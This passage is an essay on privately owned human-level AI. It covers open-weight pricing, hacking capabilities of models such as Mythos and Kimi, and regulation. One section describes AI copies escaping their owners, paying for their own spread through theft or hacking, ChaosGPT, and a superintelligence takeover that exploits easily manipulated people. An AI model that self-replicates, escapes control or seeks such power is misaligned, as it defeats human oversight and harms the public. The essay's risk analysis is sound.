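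Freely copied models are a bigger threat to the companies that pay for the most expensive training. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.8 at $25 per million tokens written, while GLM-5.2 cost $4.40. A laboratory can charge more as long as its model is clearly better or comes with a better harness. SemiAnalysis's staff preferred Claude to a higher-scoring open model and found the difference worth paying for. Cloutier and colleagues accept that leading laboratories would lose their profit margins if models became interchangeable, but think their own results are less worrying for those companies than they first appear.

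Human-level ability could weaken the laboratories' position in routine work. If an open model can reliably do the office manager's job, the firm has little reason to pay for a hosted model that is better at mathematics. Laboratories would still have customers for research, difficult programming and other work where a slight improvement is worth a lot, but they would have trouble recovering training costs from everyone else.

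The effect on data centres is different because most people who use open models still rent someone else's chips. OpenRouter's 23 hosts all need hardware. If customers move from Claude to an open model, Anthropic loses revenue, but the owner of a data centre may get a new tenant. Lower prices could also increase total demand for computing if people used the models far more.

Borrowing makes overestimating demand more dangerous. Suppose a company borrows $7 billion towards a $10 billion data centre at 7 per cent interest and repays about $1.7 billion a year for five years. If it takes in $2.5 billion a year and spends $400 million on power and staff, it has $400 million left after paying its lenders. A 20 per cent fall in revenue would leave it about $100 million short. A data centre with one large laboratory as its tenant would be especially vulnerable if that laboratory's profits disappeared.

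Boxes would take some customers from AI laboratories and data centres, but probably not most of them, because shared chips are much cheaper for anyone who uses AI only occasionally. Nvidia would lose less than the laboratories or the data centres, because it sells chips for both boxes and data centres.

### What ownership changes

Much of this would happen even if nobody could own a human-level system. A hosted AI that could do the office manager's job would also compete with office managers, leave the same physical bottlenecks, and send a large share of income to the owners of computers.

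Ownership matters mainly through its effect on price. If one company had the only human-level AI, it could charge $25 an hour for work that people do for $30. Office managers' wages would fall only a little, and the company would keep nearly all of the gain. Wages would fall as steeply as Hanson describes only if competitors pushed the price of machine labour down to its cost. Several rival laboratories might do that, or they might keep prices high. Once a good enough open model exists, any company with chips can sell it, which makes high prices much harder to maintain. That would benefit customers more but also do more harm to workers with the same skills.

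The downward pressure on prices comes from being able to copy the weights, whether they run on a desk or in a rented data centre. A sealed box with encrypted weights would do much less to lower prices, because its maker would still control the supply.

Running AI on-site would mainly change which work people are willing to give it. Lawyers, doctors and firms like OpenFaaS hold records that they can't or won't send to an outside company, which has protected some of their staff from competition with hosted AI. A capable box would remove that protection. Small firms in countries that a provider doesn't serve could also use the same AI labour as their competitors abroad, if they could buy the hardware.

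## What dangers would it bring, and could it be governed?

A fraudster could buy the same box as the engineering firm. It would write fake invoices as well as it checks real ones, and its maker would never know. The box could also do harm that nobody intended if it kept acting after its owner had lost control of it. There is much more evidence about misuse, mostly about hacking, than about loss of control.

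### What a provider can do

The provider of a hosted system handles every request, so it can watch for misuse, usually with a separate program that flags suspicious requests. It can refuse those requests, close the customer's account or give its records to the police. If somebody finds a way around the safeguards, the provider can fix the weakness for all its customers at once. It can also relax safeguards for customers it trusts. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that lets security professionals work without some of the usual safeguards against hacking.

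The maker of a box loses most of these powers. How many it keeps depends on whether it seals the weights inside the machine or publishes them.

| Power | Hosted system | Sealed box | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse | Yes | Only while the box is online | No |
| Refuse requests | Yes | Yes, unless the owner breaks the seal | Only in unaltered copies |
| Fix a weakness | At once, for everyone | When the owner installs an update | Only for owners who want the fix |
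| Cut off a user | Yes | Only with a regular licence check | No |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Only with a regular licence check | No |

People who have a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards. AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses its other ways to control the model, because anyone with a copy can share it and run it unmonitored. If the user runs the model on rented servers, the cloud company can still close the account, but it may not know what the model is doing.

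Safeguards on hosted models also fail. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of its newest kind of model.

### What a head start buys

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, but did not release to the public. Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that it was a general-purpose model. It was also unusually good at hacking, and could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had anything similar.

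Some of them fixed many security bugs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had fixed 22 in Firefox 148 with the help of an older Claude model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 that Mythos had found. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

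Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. By late May, people had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. Anthropic had by then reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

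The results also drew criticism from Schneier (2026), who in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* found the data "fishy" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A later count by Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, supports part of his complaint. About five months into the project, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while its dashboard showed 421. Both figures are less than 2 per cent of the 26,153 flaws that Anthropic said it had found. Among flaws rated by both maintainers and Claude, maintainers rated 51 per cent as serious, while Claude rated 92 per cent as serious. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

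Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) helps to explain the disagreement by separating skill at writing exploits from skill at finding flaws. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear, because the project came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

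The delay therefore most helped organisations that could fix their own code and send the fixes straight to their users. It helped volunteers much less, as they already had more reports than they could handle.

### How long the head start lasted

On August 14, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks GLM-5.3 was the open model that reached the level of Mythos, and that Mythos' head start over open models lasted less than five months.

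Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 further back, six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. But in November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open model to match Mythos 5, the slightly stronger version that Anthropic released in June. By this stricter standard, the head start lasted about seven months.

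*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that AISI had Kimi and Mythos 5 attack simulated company networks. Kimi completed the whole attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be chance. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 only came close. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Neither model could break into the hardest network, though two newer hosted models from OpenAI had done so. None of the networks had people defending them, so the results don't show that Kimi could break into a well-protected company.

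Reassuring results go out of date quickly. In July, British and American government testers examined the previous version, Kimi K3. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on turning a known flaw into a working exploit. The July and December tests were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a policy based on the July result would have been out of date after about four months.

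### How much harm do open weights add?

The marginal risk of publishing a model is the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with other tools. In August 2025 this risk looked small. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it trained a copy to be as capable as possible at hacking and dangerous biology. The copy was weaker than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI did not consider highly dangerous in either field. The copy was also at most slightly better at biology than the open models already available.

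The evidence from 2026 is more worrying. When developers fix a flaw in open-source software, they often publish the new code before most users receive the update, so attackers can use the change to find the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could build exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 Windows ones, a job that used to require scarce experts. Anthropic can watch for customers who try this with Mythos, but nobody can do so when someone runs a private copy of GLM-5.3.

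In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less "fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. A run of serious flaws in widely used software followed, which people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it. He notes that the Firefox attack works only if a victim visits the attacker's website, so a working exploit is only one step in committing a crime.

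Counting newly discovered flaws can't settle the question, because defenders find them too. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed were 262 per cent above their 2025 level in May, most likely because defenders were using AI to search for them. A better measure would be the number of successful attacks in which an open model gave help that a hosted model would have refused. Investigators rarely know which model an attacker used, so nobody has a good count.

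So far, open models seem to have made hacking cheaper and faster without causing a general breakdown. But models as capable as Mythos have been downloadable for only a few months at most. Hacking may also be a poor guide to other dangers, because a company can often restore a hacked computer from a backup, while an epidemic would be much harder to undo. A small increase in the risk of an epidemic would therefore matter far more.

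### Machines that act for themselves

An AI is out of control if it pursues something its owner doesn't want and the owner can't stop it. A brain in a box that worked unsupervised for a month would have more chances to get out of control than a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

It would also be easy to copy. Over an office connection of 100 megabits a second, sending a trillion-parameter model of 500 gigabytes takes

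500 × 8,000 megabits ÷ 100 megabits per second = 40,000 seconds,

or about 11 hours. A 13.5-gigabyte model takes 18 minutes. A hosted model would have to steal its own weights to escape from its provider, but an open model's weights are already available to download. The provider of a hosted system can also shut down every copy at once. If one of a million privately owned copies began to spread, no one could switch off the rest.

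A stray copy would need a computer to run on. At the earlier estimate of $190 a month for a desktop machine, an agent that earned $380 a month could pay for itself and one more copy. If every copy did this every month, there would be about 4,000 after a year. But if boxes were common, competition would push the price of machine labour towards its cost, as in Hanson's model, and a copy that earned its money legally would have little left to pay for another. Stealing money or breaking into other people's computers would work better. Stray copies might look much like organised cybercrime, and the defences would be similar.

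Some owners would deliberately let an agent loose. In 2023 someone gave a program called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for weapons and posted on Twitter, but got no further, because the model behind it could not carry out a long plan. If millions of capable boxes were privately owned, someone would almost certainly try again.

A single human-level machine would be about as dangerous as one clever criminal who never sleeps. *Foom & Doom 1* is about superintelligence, which would be much more powerful. If Byrnes is right about how quickly it will follow human-level AI, the first superintelligent system would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it would be able to crush or take over all its competitors.

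His argument uses an idea from Yudkowsky and Christiano called free energy, meaning unused opportunities to gain power. These include profitable businesses that no one has started, computers that no one has hacked or secured, and people who are easy to manipulate. Christiano hopes that well-behaved AI systems will use up these opportunities first, leaving little for a dangerous one. *Foom & Doom 1* replies that the supply depends on ability. A superintelligence would find opportunities that ordinary AI had missed, so it would still have many to exploit in a world full of human-level boxes. Its power would also build on itself, because each chip it stole would make it better at stealing more.

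Byrnes thinks that even if progress came in three or five steps, at least one would be big enough to give the leader control. This is the weakest part of his case, because if Greenblatt is right that weaker and more expensive versions will come first, there could be many small steps, with companies and governments adapting to each. Current AI developers are close enough together that none could overpower the others, but this is only weak evidence against Byrnes, since he is describing a method that none of them has.

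He also gives a reason to distrust safety tests even for much less powerful machines. A system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during the test and work it out a month later. The office needs a machine that can learn in this way, but a safety certificate issued at the factory would no longer describe the machine in use.

### The case for wide ownership

Hosted AI concentrates power in a few companies and in the governments that can give them orders. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Businesses abroad that depended on the model had no say in this, but they could have kept working if they had downloaded an open model instead.

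Tyranny is a more serious worry. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and clerks, who can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly. A government with human-level AI could replace many of them with obedient copies of the AI. If ordinary people, newspapers, courts and opposition parties had their own AI, they could at least check official claims, understand complicated laws and organise without asking permission from a company the government could pressure.

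Wide ownership also makes a single failure less damaging. An outage at one provider can stop the work of all its customers, while a broken power supply stops only one box. AISI adds that open weights give users a stable model that the provider can't change or discontinue, and allow some safety research that would otherwise be impossible. However, a million copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them, and nobody can force every owner to install a fix.

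Wide ownership makes AI harder to monopolise, but power would still be unequal because people with more chips could run more copies. A government with a large data centre could run a million copies that worked together. A million households with one box each would have the same number, but they would have to agree on what to do. A would-be tyrant could also download the open model.

Whether it makes people safer depends on whether defenders gain as much as attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks they do. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics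 in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Delangue's argument is strongest for software, where one good fix can protect everyone who installs it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because owning a box doesn't help a person resist a virus. *Foom & Doom 1* also mentions the physicist Michael Nielsen's worry that many independent owners of destructive technology might fail to coordinate well enough to avoid disaster, even if none of them could rule the world.

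### Which rules reach a box?

Laws against fraud and hacking already apply to anyone who uses a box to commit those crimes, but they work mainly after the harm is done. Newer AI laws are meant to reduce the danger earlier, mostly by placing duties on the companies that develop the largest models.

| Rule | Who or what it covers | Would it reach a box? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | A large model before release; hardly at all afterwards |
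| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Only if a large developer made it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Only if a large developer made it |
| US chip export controls | Fast chips sold to certain countries | Some of the hardware |
| US export controls on models | Access to particular closed models | Not once the weights are public |
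| US pre-release access framework | Closed models whose developers agree to take part | No |

The EU's law, which reaches furthest, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of smaller open-source models are exempt from much of the paperwork, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models above the threshold, so their developers have the extra duties even if they publish the weights. The European Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk.

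These duties are most useful before release, when the developer can still decide to keep the weights private. Afterwards, the Commission can fine the developer, but it can't recall the copies. The Act also places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

California requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires reports within 72 hours. Both laws would impose these duties on a company like OpenAI if it sold a box, but not on ten people in a basement with no revenue. Reporting also works badly for any open model, because the developer may never hear about an incident on somebody else's machine.

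American controls on chips miss most of the hardware that a box needs. The version from October 2023 scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. For chips not marketed for data centres, the limit was 4,800. The DGX Spark's chip scores only

250 × 8 = 2,000.

The RTX 4090 gaming card was over the US export limit, so Nvidia made a slower version for China. The US government has changed its chip export rules several times since, but they are still aimed mainly at large data centres. The rules can slow the training of new models more easily than they can stop people from running existing ones.

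Controls on models work only while someone keeps the weights secure. The Biden administration announced export controls on the most powerful closed models in January 2025 but exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. The June 2026 order to Anthropic could work because Anthropic ran the servers. A similar order could not have removed copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro from computers around the world, and its developer is in Beijing.

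In June 2026 an executive order also called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. According to The Next Web, the framework does not cover open-source models so far. A check before release matters most for these models, since nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

### Why limits on computing weaken

Governments chose training compute as a threshold for good reasons. Developers can estimate it before training starts, it is hard to fake, and the most capable models have needed the most of it. The trouble is that a fixed limit covers less and less as methods improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model that now takes *C* operations to train will fall below a limit *T* after

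years = ln(*C* ÷ *T*) ÷ ln *g*.

An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will fall below the EU's limit in 2.2 years if *g* is 2.8, as Epoch AI estimates, or in nine months if *g* is 20, as MIRI estimates.

DeepSeek V3 was already trained with fewer operations than the EU's limit of 10²⁵, though it is a better model than Llama 3.1 405B, which took Meta about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The system Byrnes imagines would take 2 × 10²² operations, 1/500 of the EU's limit and 1/5,000 of California's.

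A model's ability can also rise without another huge training run. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to later training. Its scores on tests of exploiting security flaws more than doubled, and its hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected. Better harnesses can add more ability after training ends.

Lowering the limit would cover a larger number of dangerous models, but also many harmless ones. A limit low enough to cover Byrnes's system would apply to anyone who spent about $42,000 on training, including many universities and start-ups. Regulators could instead test what models can do, as AISI does, but they would first have to know that a model existed.

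Byrnes is even more pessimistic about controlling the research behind such a system. He thinks it largely involves people experimenting with toy models and publishing the results, which governments would find very hard to regulate. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the restrictions failed to stop it spreading and a court found them unconstitutional. The only realistic way he sees to slow the last stage is for a group far ahead of everyone else to keep its method secret and use its lead for testing, which he thinks would gain months at best.

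His argument is much less of a problem for governments if human-level AI first comes from a large company. Compute limits would then cover the first system and give regulators some time before smaller developers caught up. The value of the limits would depend on what people did with that time.

### What could still work

Developers could delay publishing their weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, which gave outsiders some time to study it first. A government could go further and require developers to wait until the makers of important software had used an equally capable hosted model for six months. Open models already trail by about that long, so the rule might not hold their developers back much. The strongest objection is that one developer who refuses to wait ends the delay for everyone, and many of the best open models come from China.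 A short delay also achieves little. Z.ai waited only two weeks, which is how long maintainers took, on average, to fix one serious flaw that Mythos had found.

Controls could also be built into chips, which could report their location, refuse to join large clusters without a licence or run only approved models. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced chips to include location verification. That might help to detect smuggling into large data centres. It would do little to control a brain in a box, because millions of suitable machines already exist without such controls, and an owner with time and physical access might disable the controls on newer ones. Byrnes calls ten of Nvidia's H100 chips "all-but-impossible to track or govern". A control strong enough to stop people running unapproved models would also let whoever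 approves models switch off everyone's AI, creating the concentration of power that wide ownership is meant to prevent.

Screening can work when somebody tries to do harm, whichever AI they used. A person who designs a dangerous virus on a disconnected computer still needs physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check the customer's identity and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. These checks have to improve as AI does. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could slip past screening software. After a fix, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The main weakness is that a customer can look for a company that doesn't screen, or buy a laboratory machine that makes DNA, so screening needs to be close to universal.

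Banks can run similar checks on money transfers. At one bank in Anthropic's project, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Such a check would work just as well if the criminal had used a private box. But people can do much harm without going through a bank or a DNA company. Someone who wants to shut down a factory's computers, for example, may need only an internet connection.

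That leaves stronger defences, which are useful even if every attempt to control AI fails. Software makers can search their own code for flaws before attackers do, and their customers can install fixes faster, keep backups and require more than a password to log in. Open models can help with the search. Cisco has released one, Antares, for this purpose. A firm that can't send its code to an outside provider can check it on a box.

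The best objection is that defence is slow and uneven. Publishing a fix helps attackers until users install it, and a hospital may not be able to restart its equipment whenever an update arrives. Volunteer maintainers need money and help as well as more reports. The engineering firm's shoebox has a similar problem. While it is disconnected, nobody can break into it over the internet, but it gets security updates only if someone carries them in on a memory stick.
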